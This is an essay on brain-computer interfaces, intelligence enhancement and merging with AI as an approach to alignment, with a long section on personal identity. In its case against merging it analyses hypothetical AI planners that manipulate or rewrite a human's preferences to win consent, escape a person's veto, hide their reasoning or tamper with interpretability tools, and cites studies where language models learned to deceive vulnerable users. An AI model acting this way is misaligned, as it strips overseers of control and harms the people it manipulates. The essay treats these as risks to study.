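Another proposal is to make alignment researchers more intelligent. Its most ambitious supporters want a two-way link between a researcher's brain and an exocortex, an external computer that acts as an extension of the brain. The computer could then send its results to the researcher as brain activity, in patterns her brain already uses, instead of through her eyes and ears.

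Supporters claim that this would give people about ten times as much working memory, which holds whatever they are thinking about at the moment. A mathematician who can keep five steps of a proof in mind might then keep fifty. Supporters also expect longer chains of reasoning, because an artificial network can carry out more steps in a row than the cortex can in the same fraction of a second. Two researchers with such links might eventually share an idea without putting it into words.

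In this design, an artificial neural network reads activity from the cortex, computes something and writes activity back. If the result does not match what the brain expected, the brain should produce some kind of error signal, which the network would use to adjust itself. Over time, the brain would come to treat the network as extra cortex. Supporters guess that this could take less than a year after connection, perhaps with drugs that make an adult brain as adaptable as a child's. But nobody has shown that an implant can pick up a suitable error signal, and supporters list several places where it might be, including the branches of neurons and the glial cells around them. *Research direction*, a similar proposal to train a network to predict and write brain activity, is labelled "highly speculative" and includes a note that its authors are not neuroscientists.

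*Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) suggests that adding wired connections between distant parts of the brain might raise intelligence. The fibres that carry fast signals over these distances are thick, so the skull has room for only a limited number, and wires take up less space. But the brain reportedly has more than 200 million long-range fibres already, about 200,000 for every electrode in Neuralink's implant.

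Even people who want an exocortex think that current implants are the wrong starting point. Precision Neuroscience's implant has about 4,000 electrodes, roughly four times as many as Neuralink's. A few thousand well-placed electrodes are enough to decode a cursor movement or a speech sound, and adding more makes an implant costlier and harder to get approved. One supporter estimates that an exocortex would need a few hundred million connections. So much data would overwhelm a low-power wireless link, and the electronics would produce too much heat. The device would probably need optical fibres, a power cable and cooling pipes running through the skull, which regulators are unlikely to allow in a healthy person.

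The electrodes also damage the brain. Neuroscientists call the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records its "butcher number". Comments on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a report on a meeting about brain technology and AI safety, give figures of about 200 for the Utah array, an older type of implant, and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a research probe with limited use in people. At the Utah array's rate, 200 million connections would destroy 40 billion neurons, nearly half of those in the brain, compared with 500 million at the Neuropixels rate.

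The same comments cite an estimate that the number of neurons scientists can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from a generous starting point of 10,000 to 200 million would take just over a century. A new method could make it possible to reach that number much sooner. Light and ultrasound do less damage than electrodes, but brain tissue scatters light. Ultrasound normally can't resolve anything much smaller than a tenth of a millimetre, which is several times the width of a typical neuron's body.

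Better hardware might not produce better researchers. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, points out in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that much of the difference in ability between people arises while the brain is developing, so large gains may be hard in adults. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that nobody knows how to greatly increase a mind's intelligence without changing its values, and that this is as much a problem for people as for AI.

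### Cyborgism: working closely with AI through text

A third group wants to get the benefits of working closely with AI without any implant, by using language models to extend a person's own thinking. People on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, call this cyborgism, though the word sometimes covers brain implants too.

For example, a researcher looking for flaws in a safety test might write half a page and ask a model for six ways to continue. She drops four, combines the other two, corrects a mistake and asks for the next step. The model supplies more ideas than she would have had alone, and she decides which to pursue. Everything it contributes is on the page, so she can check it before relying on it, and a colleague can check it later.

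These tools need no surgery or medical approval, and one that doesn't work can be replaced in an afternoon. Companies can also sell them for other kinds of work, which helps pay for their development. One supporter who commented on the workshop report suggests measuring progress by asking researchers how much a tool has sped up their work. This is easy, but people can feel productive without producing anything better, so someone would also need to compare the results.

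The main difficulty is that the partnership may not stay useful for long. Some writers expect a "cyborg period" in each field, when a person with an AI does better than either alone. It ends when the person's corrections no longer improve the AI's work. After that, a researcher can keep choosing between the model's suggestions, but her choices will help less, and she may not be able to tell.

### The 2023 workshop and what followed

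Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours in January 2023 to consider how brain technology might help with alignment. They sorted their ideas into six groups.

| Approach | An example from the workshop | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting human knowledge | Infer what people value from a very large collection of brain recordings | Read access |
| Enhancing people | Let AI researchers share concepts from brain to brain | Read and write access |
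| Understanding how people form values | Find out how the brain develops moral reasoning, then build something similar into AI | Brain research, with no lasting link |
| Cyborgism | Steer a model with recordings of people thinking about good things | Read access, or only text in the narrower version |
| Whole brain emulation | Run copies of human minds on computers and have them work on alignment | A working computer model of a whole brain |
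| Reward signals | Let an AI test people's reactions to actions it is considering | Read access for very many people |

The participants thought the approaches most likely to help were also the least feasible and the slowest. Cyborgism, defined broadly to include brain recordings, was an exception because they rated it hard to achieve but not especially helpful. These rankings reflect the views of a small group after a short discussion. Nobody volunteered to rank the costs, so the organisers quickly did it themselves.

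Some of the ideas have since led to research. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a small step towards reward signals, and *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) and *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) belong to the same line of work. The workshop report also favoured ultrasound over electrodes. Merge Labs grew out of a team that works with ultrasound, but alignment research is at most a possible by-product of its business.

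### The timing objection

The most common objection to enhancement is that it would come too late. *We have to Upgrade*, a March 2023 post in favour of BCIs, guessed that people would need about 15 years to enhance their minds. It expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, in three or four years, and a loss of human control two or three years after that. On those guesses, enhancement would arrive about nine years after humans lost control.

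Shulman replied that enhancement could help if many people had it before AGI, but that it would probably achieve little by then. He also thought it would not let people keep up with AGI for more than "a few weeks or months". AI research would keep improving the machines while human brains stayed much the same, and a person paired with an AI would soon be effectively just an AI. Enhancement would therefore have to be useful early, by helping people make better decisions about the first very capable systems.

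Shulman was no more hopeful about brain data. He argued that an AI that is trying to help will understand people when they speak, and that human thinking is a bigger bottleneck than communication. This is a good argument against using an implant to instruct a helpful AI, but it is less convincing against using brain data in training, because the purpose of that training is to make the AI helpful. He did allow that brain interfaces might be useful for diplomacy, for instance if American and Chinese leaders could use them to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty.

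Some people have changed their plans because of the timing problem. AE Studio originally hoped BCIs would enhance people enough to solve alignment, but it moved most of its effort to direct work on AI once it expected AGI sooner. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* had left a neuroscience doctorate for similar reasons and concluded that delaying dangerous AI was easier than speeding up enhancement. Norman, one of the workshop's organisers, accepts that better interfaces may come too late but still thinks they are worth developing, since the work mostly uses money and expertise that would not otherwise go to alignment research.

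*New cause area*, a 2026 essay in favour of enhancement, mainly through genetics, gives a different answer. It gives priority to pausing AI development, but argues that people would still need a long-term way out of the danger. It roughly estimates that having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. The estimate depends on a fair chance that AGI is still decades away, or that governments hold it back. Musk and Altman can't rely on this answer, since they doubt that anyone will stop AI.

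The objection matters much less for brain data and cyborgism, because sensor caps and language models already exist and researchers can test now whether they help.

### Enhancement also speeds up the building of AI

An enhanced researcher could work on making AI more powerful instead of making it safe. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) sets out this worry in detail, although its author supports enhancement. People who build more capable AI can run many experiments, see quickly what works and divide the work between large teams. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run, and their ideas are harder to combine. Most of the pay and prestige also goes to people who build AI. Extra brainpower would therefore probably speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety.

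Speeding up AGI and alignment research equally might not help either. If AGI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twenty, doubling the speed of all research brings them to five years and ten. Alignment still comes second, and governments have five fewer years to act. Cleverer scientists can do little to speed up passing a law or negotiating a treaty.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by the same author, argues that enhancement would still do more good than harm. Building something dangerous usually takes less understanding than making it safe, so extra intelligence should help most with safety. Smarter researchers might also see the danger sooner and refuse to build dangerous systems. A commenter on the later essay doubts this, because millions of very intelligent people already exist and almost none work on the risks of AI.

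Supporters could reply that the first enhancements can go to people who work on safety. With implants this might be possible for a while, since each one requires an operation and a manufacturer can choose its first customers. But the researchers could later change jobs, and the workshop report warned that investors may want the technology for themselves. *HIA and X-risk part 2* rejects restricted access as "largely infeasible" and ethically fraught. Someone would have to decide who deserved enhancement, and everyone else would have good reason to object.

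Brain data poses a milder form of the same problem. Donoso hopes it will make AI better at planning and handling unfamiliar problems, as well as better aligned with human values. A company that collected recordings for safety research could use them for all three purposes, and better planning would be easier to sell than better alignment.

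## The case against: merging does not make an unsafe AI safe

In a 2016 interview, Musk said that if everyone who wanted a link to AI could have one, nobody would need to worry about an evil dictator AI, "because we are the AI collectively". Merging seems to be quite unpopular as a safety strategy among people who work on AI safety, according to *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*. The 2021 essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous niplav, gives the fullest explanation of why. niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, expects BCI research to do some good overall but objects to the idea that a link could make an unsafe AI safe.

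### What is at the other end of the link

If a farmer connects his brain to an AI system that plans the work on his farm, the effect on his safety depends on what the system was like beforehand.

If an AI is already aligned with its user, a brain-computer interface (BCI) may save the user time, but typing instructions would be just as safe. In a comment that a reader quoted under niplav's essay, Shulman called using a BCI to create aligned AGI "superfluous" because there would already have to be an aligned AGI to connect to. That AGI could also build the BCI later, if people still wanted one.

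A misaligned system pursues something the farmer doesn't intend, and connecting it to his brain doesn't fix that. The connection also gives the system a new way to observe him and, if it includes write access, to change him.

If an AI system has no goals of its own, a farmer who connects his mind to it has no second agent to merge with. A program that forecasts rain or recalls the yield of every field would make him a better farmer, but this is enhancement rather than merging. He would still have to deal with whatever goal-directed systems other people had built.

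Alignment comes in degrees, so real systems don't fit these cases neatly. A planner might share nearly all of the farmer's aims but put too much weight on this year's profit. A link could then help the farmer notice the mistake sooner. niplav accepts a version of this argument, suggesting that a person with a BCI might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and catch undesirable steps, such as attempts to conceal part of that reasoning. This is the best reason to think that a link could improve safety, but it applies only if the system is already aligned well enough to leave its reasoning readable and accept corrections. Supporters would also need to show that the link removes more mistakes than it introduces, and that a screen showing the same reasoning wouldn't do as well.

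A tool can also turn into an agent. A language model that only completes text becomes part of a goal-directed system when a company adds software that lets it plan and act. A person whose implant connects to a harmless tool might therefore be connected to an agent after an update.

An AI that is aligned with the farmer could still be unsafe for his neighbours. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that people in control of an AI may give it contradictory or malicious orders. If the farmer wanted to ruin a rival by poisoning a stream, a perfectly obedient AI would help him.

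### Which part of the pair decides what

niplav looked for a public explanation of how merging with AI would work and found none. The essay therefore considers what the human part might contribute, starting with values. As in the proposals to use brain activity as a reward signal, the farmer would react to possible results, and the AI would look for the surest way to reach his favourites. It would be quicker to read his values directly from his brain, but niplav doubts that this is possible. A brain probably doesn't keep what a person ultimately wants separate from his habits and from the things he wants only as a means to something else.

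If an AI system is most likely to go wrong in long-term planning, engineers could leave that part out and have a person with a brain-computer interface do it, while the AI handled only the short-term steps. This is one of the more concrete proposals for merging, and it would limit what the AI could do by itself. But it would also give up the superhuman planning that made people want to merge, and a competitor could build an AI that does its own long-term planning.

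Or the person could have the power to overrule the AI's choices. This is closest to what most people mean by staying in charge, but it gives a goal-directed AI a reason to evade that person's control.

Even a complete description of the person's role would not settle which of his thoughts should count as his judgement. An early reply to Musk in The Conversation gives the example of an airport guard with an implant that scans every face for possible threats. The software would have to interpret the guard's thoughts while filtering out passing ideas and unconscious prejudice. The filter's designer would therefore decide which thoughts were the guard's real judgement.

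Capacity is a further problem, and Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses it in a formula. Call the brain's processing capacity Φ and the information it must handle to work with the machine *I*. The brain can't handle more than its capacity, so *I* ≤ Φ. If the capacity to give real consent is a function *g* that rises with both, then

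*g*(Φ, *I*) ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ).

The size of the machine does not appear on the right-hand side. A farmer attached to a thousand times more computing power could make much bigger plans, but he could consent to them only with the brain he had before. This result follows almost directly from Kitamura's assumption that a person's own brain must do the processing that makes consent valid. Someone who thinks the machine has become part of the person will reject that assumption, but then has to explain why the machine's approval of its own plan should count as the person's.

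### The incentive to get around the human part

The farmer's power to overrule a misaligned planner stands in the way of its goal whenever they disagree. niplav argues that such a system would have reason to remove him from the partnership, whatever its goal was. Philosophers call a step like this instrumentally convergent, meaning that systems with very different goals may all take it because it helps with each of them. Getting more resources and avoiding shutdown are the usual examples. The system could remove the farmer without harming him, either by sending him so many requests for approval that he stopped reading them or by changing his mind.

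The essay assumes that the AI is a maximiser, a system that always takes the action it predicts will raise its score the most. Today's language models don't obviously work this way. They learn from human writing and several kinds of feedback, and they can weigh one aim against another.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) builds a reply on this. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might have similar scruples. It might also be misaligned in some trivial way, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, which would give it no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would then give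 everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model's answer was no. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a question about morals doesn't show what an agent would do halfway through a task.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The worry about merging requires only that a planner influence one man about one plan. Plenty of people who would never rob a bank will mislead others slightly to get a project approved.

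*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains why a tendency to seek power matters even if it is disputed. If agents would seek power by default under most possible goals, developers can't be extremely confident, before they first release a new system, that training has removed the tendency. Clark (2026) acknowledges in *The Veto Variable* that an AI unsure what its goal should be is an exception, because a person's objection gives it useful information.

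### A planner that needs consent

Rewards for AI systems usually depend in some way on what people do. A system that can easily influence people will therefore often have an incentive to do so, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The farmer's planner shows how much the type of link matters.

Suppose the planner's score is the farm's profit, and it can't act without the farmer's consent. Draining a wet meadow to plant maize would score 100 points, and a plan that keeps the meadow would score 70. The farmer is fond of the meadow, so if the planner doesn't try to influence him, there is a 10% chance that he would agree to drain it and a 95% chance that he would agree to the other plan. The planner can make one proposal and scores nothing if he refuses. Before proposing, it can work on changing his mind, which lowers its score by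 a few points.

| What the planner does | Chance that he consents | Points if he consents | Cost of influence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes keeping the meadow | 95% | 70 | 0 | 66.5 |
| Proposes draining it, with no influence | 10% | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Picks arguments using read access, with little practice | 50% | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Picks arguments using read access, after long practice | 80% | 100 | 5 | 75 |
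| Uses write access to make him like the idea | 90% | 100 | 2 | 88 |

With no link to the man's brain, or when it first gets read access, the planner scores highest by giving up on drainage and proposing the plan he likes. Once it has learned which arguments work on him, it scores higher by changing his mind than by changing the plan. Write access makes changing his mind easier and more reliable. The planner never overrides his veto, but he loses the meadow because he approves the drainage, freely as far as he can tell.

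*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in a formal model where the AI's influence also changes how the person rates that influence. In its example, which uses invented numbers, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI's score is the sum of his ratings at the time, influencing him produces a net gain from the third exposure onwards.

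Using Bob's original views to score everything would protect him but harm someone who starts out with unhealthy beliefs, because the AI would keep encouraging those beliefs. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be very useful.

Supporters of merging could reply that the planner would behave differently if someone were watching. Suppose an independent inspector reads the log of every stimulation and cancels the plan whenever she finds tampering. If she catches one case in four, write access brings the planner an expected 65.5 points, less than it would get by proposing to keep the meadow. This is encouraging, but the improvement comes from the inspector, not the link. She would also need to catch more cases when more was at stake, about 62% if draining the meadow were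 worth 200 points.

### Read access and persuasion

niplav thinks that limiting the link to read access rules out a direct takeover of the person. But the system can still learn how to persuade him. While the farmer reads a proposal, his implant might record that his interest fades at the word "profit" and rises when the text mentions his daughter taking over the farm. The next proposal could open with the daughter, and every sentence in it could be true.

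AI systems can learn to manipulate people without brain data. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that software trained to pick videos or posts for long-term results has an incentive to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

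The users were computer simulations, so the experiment didn't measure how well the same tactics would work on people. But it showed that a model can learn from text alone which users to manipulate, and brain data might make vulnerable people easier to find.

Current decoders would limit how much a system could learn, but a persuader doesn't need to read thoughts. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, stress that no system can read arbitrary thoughts. One decoder trained on hours of a person's brain scans could produce only a rough paraphrase of the words he had in mind. Consumer headsets give crude estimates of stress or focus. But even a crude estimate of interest, collected over hundreds of conversations, might be enough to show which of two arguments works better.

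niplav also describes a way for an AI to influence someone who is inspecting it. An AI that knew which tools a researcher was using to look at its internal workings might alter them so that the tools showed her something misleading, such as signs that it was suffering. This would work through an ordinary screen, so cutting off access to the brain would not prevent it.

### Write access and untested defences

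People get a lot of practice at resisting persuasion. They learn to distrust flattery and salesmen who rush them, and niplav suggests that evolution has helped, since our ancestors had to deal with manipulative people too. But nobody has practice at resisting a change to their own neurons. If electrodes made the farmer feel calm whenever he thought about draining the meadow, he might conclude that he had come round to the idea.

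Doctors have already seen cruder effects in some people with Parkinson's disease, who become elated or impulsive when a device begins to stimulate a region deep in the brain. Changing the settings often reverses this. But no one has shown that a device can give a person a particular belief or desire. The worst case in the essay, in which an AI takes control of a person and uses him to set up more copies of itself, is speculation. Making someone feel better about a plan looks much easier, and in the farmer's case it would be enough.

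Engineers could restrict stimulation to a few signals in one small region. niplav expects this to help only partly, because the brain's regions are closely connected and a change in one can affect others. Tight restrictions would also remove much of the benefit people hope to get from merging.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They want the law to hold AI systems that act on brain data to the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. A separate "guardian" model inside the device would enforce these duties. For example, it would stop a robotic arm from acting on brain activity that comes before a conscious decision, and it would regularly check the system's interpretations against what the user then did. The guardian would also have to be aligned, so the original problem remains, but its job is much narrower than running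 someone's life, and outsiders could test it separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not yet tested the design experimentally.

Supporters can also answer that people can connect in stages. The farmer could start with a read-only link, see how the planner behaves for a few years, and allow more access as he comes to trust it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes limits that would suit this approach. Developers would compare how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor. They would then cap both the total difference over a period and the size of any single shift. Since no one can observe preferences directly, developers could compare the choices people make in a fixed set of situations.

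Gradual coupling is much safer than connecting everything at once, and it would catch many ordinary faults. But an AI's good record with a weak link is poor evidence of how it will behave with a stronger one. In the table, an inexperienced planner with read access proposes the honest plan because influence is not yet the better option. It could do this for years, building up an excellent record. If the farmer then gave it write access, influence would become the better option, even though the planner's goal had not changed. To trust it, the farmer would need evidence of what the planner was trying to do, and getting that evidence is the same alignment problem that exists without merging.

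### Would selection remove the human part?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the long-term risks of AI, argue that machines would gradually displace merged people through something like natural selection, even if no AI schemed against its human partner. In their view, the code and hardware that do most to keep themselves running and get reproduced will spread. Computer hardware comes in standard parts that factories can copy, replace and add to, and the parts exchange data far faster than people can talk, whereas brains are slow and each one is different. Landry and Ellen accept that hybrids might exist for a while, but they expect them to perform worse than machines alone and so die out.

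Even Kurzweil has accepted part of this argument. According to a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, he thought connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala quoted the passage in a comment that a reader linked under niplav's essay.

The speed of selection depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose merged companies and AI-only companies each start with half of a market. If the merged companies grow by 7% a year and the AI-only ones by 10%, the merged companies still have about a fifth of the market after 50 years, and are 29 times as big as when they started. If the AI-only companies grow by 50% a year instead, the merged companies' share falls to about 3% within ten years. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer to the truth.

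Public demand and regulation could also keep humans in merged systems. People still pay to watch human chess champions, although computers have played better for many years, and regulators still require pilots on airliners that autopilots fly for most of the journey. But a country that dropped such rules might gain an advantage over the rest. Mixed systems can also last if each part does something that the other does badly. AI companies, for example, run their models on specialised chips but use ordinary processors to coordinate the work. A human brain would need a similar role, and supporters of merging have not said what it would be once AI surpasses people at everything.

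Landry and Ellen are right that a merged pair would be under pressure to give the human, its slower member, less to do. They have not shown that this pressure would always overcome laws and the wishes of customers and owners who want to keep people involved. If it did, staying separate from AI would not protect anyone either, because the machines would outcompete unconnected people too. Their argument is a stronger reason not to build AI that can maintain and reproduce itself than to avoid implants.

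## The case that merging could end or dilute the person

Even an AI perfectly aligned with the person who merges with it could do her no good, because she might not exist afterwards. The philosopher Susan Schneider makes this case in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she calls herself a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to extend people's lives and abilities. She says she would gladly accept many enhancements "if only I knew that I would still be me".

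### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Schneider imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements. One package, called Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Suppose Ruth, a piano teacher, buys it. In the first year, a chip takes over forming new memories from her hippocampus, the brain region mainly responsible for this. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) reports that a laboratory at the University of Southern California is already developing an artificial hippocampus for people with severe memory loss. Other chips take over Ruth's attention, then her hearing, then her planning, and in the fifth year the last of her brain tissue stops working. After each operation, she recognises her pupils, plays as well as before and says she feels like herself.

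Schneider's argument against buying Merge goes roughly like this:

1. Merge benefits Ruth only if she still exists afterwards.
2. Whether she exists depends on her essential properties, the ones she can't lose without ceasing to be.
3. Philosophers disagree about what these are, and on some leading views Merge would destroy them.
4. Nobody can settle the matter by observing or questioning the result, because whoever comes out will remember being Ruth and will claim to be her.

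Conclusion: Ruth would be risking her life with no way of finding out, before or after, whether she had lost it.

Doing Merge gradually makes it feel safer, but it also makes the danger harder to locate. If replacing all of Ruth's brain would kill her and replacing one small part would not, she must die somewhere in between. TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019) quotes Schneider asking whether the line falls at 15% or 75%, and answering that "any choice seems arbitrary". The lack of a sharp line doesn't prove that Ruth dies, but it does mean she can't protect herself by stopping just before the fatal step.

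### Three views of what Ruth is

On the bodily view, Ruth is her living body, and above all her brain. Merge therefore kills her, however well the chips work.

Defenders of merging reply that bodies replace their own material all the time. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book, quotes Kurzweil, who compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks and claims that neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. That claim is exaggerated, since neurons keep their DNA for life, but a lot of their material does turn over. Someone who holds the bodily view has to explain why a person would survive getting new proteins but not a new chip.

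One possible explanation is that a living cell rebuilds itself, whereas a chip comes from a factory and the cell it replaces dies. In *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, Coseru (2024) similarly suggests thinking of people as biological processes rather than things, so that constant change is part of what they are. He doubts that a system dependent on assembly lines and power grids could maintain itself as an organism does. But a person with a pacemaker also depends on a factory-made device, and nobody thinks that receiving it ended the person's existence.

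On the psychological-continuity view, Ruth is whoever inherits her memories, beliefs and character through an unbroken chain. Chips that did exactly what her neurons did would preserve her, but people would buy Merge to change. If she comes out with a vast memory, no interest in music and no patience with children, the chain may have broken. The danger on this view comes from the improvement rather than the chips, so the more Merge improves her, the greater the risk that the person who benefits is no longer Ruth.

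Many supporters of merging hold a version of this view called patternism, which treats a person as a pattern of information processing, like software. Schneider tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him into an android. After the scan, he is still lying in the scanner with his tumour, but the android also remembers being Jake. Both have his pattern, but they are in different places and about to lead different lives, so they can't both be him.

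A patternist can add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. That makes the man in the scanner the real Jake, but it also means that uploading can't save anyone. Ruth's case is different, because her pattern never jumps anywhere and no second Ruth exists, unless the company keeps a backup and switches it on. Schneider still doubts that Ruth would survive, because what she is made of changes. According to *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, the amended theory gives no principled way to separate small enhancements, which people presumably survive, from uploading, which they don't.

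Another philosopher, Pete Mandik, has a bolder answer to the problem of the duplicate. He suggests that two bodies could contain one mind, just as thousands of copies of a novel contain one story. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* (Schneider and Mandik, 2018), Schneider objects that a story or a program is abstract. It has no location and causes nothing, whereas Ruth gets tired and her thoughts move her fingers. She thinks a mind is at most one particular run of a program. This seems right in Jake's case, since knowing that an android is well gives him no relief from his tumour.

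On the no-self view, which philosophers often trace to the Buddha and David Hume, there are thoughts, feelings and memories but no further self that has them, so Ruth has no self to lose. She can decide whether to choose Merge on other grounds, such as whether the resulting being will be happy or do some good. But the view also removes a main reason for merging, since there would be nobody for it to save.

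### Parfit: survival may not be what matters

Derek Parfit, the most influential modern writer on the subject, came close to the no-self view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that people exist, but that a person's existence consists only in a body and a series of connected mental events. If Ruth knew everything that would happen to her body and those events, she would have nothing more to learn about whether the result was "really" her. In his view, she should ask how much of her mental life would carry over.

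Parfit's best-known argument imagines that surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up, both with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. So, strictly speaking, he no longer exists. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that he had lived, and it would be strange to count a double success as a death. He concluded that what people have reason to care about is psychological connectedness and continuity, which can persist even when identity doesn't.

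| What happens to Ruth | Bodily view | Psychological-continuity view | Does what matters to Parfit continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gains an AI link and keeps her whole brain | She survives | She survives unless her mind changes too much | Yes, as far as her memories, aims and character last |
| Chips gradually replace her brain and do the same work | She dies at some unclear point | She survives | Yes |
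| A company scans and copies her, leaving her brain intact | She survives, and the copy is someone else | Both have a claim, so the view needs an extra rule | Yes, in both |

Parfit's view is reassuring for someone who fears that a chip will kill her even if her mental life continues. It is less reassuring about gradual change, because connectedness comes in degrees. Suppose that Ruth loses one in a thousand of her remaining memories, habits and aims each day, and that Merge supplies new ones. No single day's change would worry her family, but after five years she would have about 16% of what she started with. People also change over a lifetime, but usually over decades and without a company choosing the replacements.

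In an earlier paper, *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit also considered two people fusing into one. Compatible desires would both survive. Conflicting desires of equal strength would cancel out, and if one was stronger, it would survive in a weakened form. He didn't regard this as simply death. But if Ruth fused with an AI whose aims were much stronger than hers, her own could fade until they made no difference, which would dilute her even if it didn't end her existence.

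### Deciding without knowing

Whether Ruth would still be conscious is a separate question, and Schneider expects it to be easier to answer. If chips can't support experience, Merge would leave something that plays the piano but feels nothing. She proposes replacing a small brain area involved in consciousness with a chip and asking the patient whether anything is missing. A reported loss would be evidence against the chip, though Schneider and Mandik admit that engineers might just have built it badly. A report that nothing is missing would be harder to interpret, because if the chip copied everything the tissue did, including its effects on speech, the patient would give that report whether or not the experience was still there.

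Others are more optimistic. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest very tentatively in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that an accurate enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious and could count as the person's survival, much like waking from a coma. Mandik describes "metaphysical daring", a willingness to bet that the mind will carry over. He argues that people who take the bet and make many digital copies of themselves might come to outnumber the cautious. Even if they did, that would not show that anyone had survived the copying.

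Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They advise people to add AI components to a working brain rather than replace any of it, and they want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity along with the medical risks. This seems sensible for a healthy person, since the possible loss is total and nobody can check for it afterwards. Someone with little time left might reasonably choose differently. Schneider told Horgan that if she had a brain tumour and a month to live, she might try some chips and hope for the best.

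These arguments don't apply to today's implants, which replace no part of the mind, and they don't rule out Musk's digital layer, which would leave the brain in place. But an addition can become a replacement without another operation. If Ruth had an exocortex for forty years, it might do more of her remembering and planning as her brain aged. When her brain died, her family would have to decide whether Ruth had died too.

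### Otto's notebook

Merging would be less alarming if minds already extended beyond the skull. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that they do. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They therefore count the notebook as part of his mind.

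They didn't think that everything a person consults is part of the mind. Otto's notebook has four features that most books lack:

- He uses it constantly and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He accepts what it says automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the last was necessary, since people also pick up beliefs without noticing.

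A common objection is that Otto has to read the notebook, so its contents reach him through his eyes like anything else in the world. Schneider and Mandik think brain implants would be a better example, because their output wouldn't have to pass through the senses. They add that a processor in the cloud could also qualify if it were as closely integrated as a normal part of the brain. Another question is whether the person does the thinking. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe the usual view that a calculator does mathematics for people instead of making them better at it. An exocortex that gave Ruth finished conclusions might likewise do her thinking for her, even if the answers appeared inside her head.

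In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and tools is part of human nature, and that fears about AI resemble Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He cites research which found that human players of the board game Go began making more original moves after AI programs surpassed them, and did not merely copy the programs. He also wants people to learn when to trust these tools, a habit he calls "extended cognitive hygiene".

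### Replacing the notebook with an AI

Suppose Otto swaps his notebook for an AI assistant that updates itself and serves millions of other people. He can easily meet the conditions of constant use and ready access, at least while the service is running.

Automatic acceptance raises a harder problem. If Otto checks an assistant carefully, it is a poor candidate for being part of his mind, but if he never questions it, he has no oversight. Clark's advice about hygiene therefore conflicts with the 1998 condition. The two can be partly reconciled, because people trust their own memories by default and still doubt them when something seems wrong. Otto might learn to treat the AI the same way, but he would need a good sense of when it makes mistakes, and each update could make that sense out of date.

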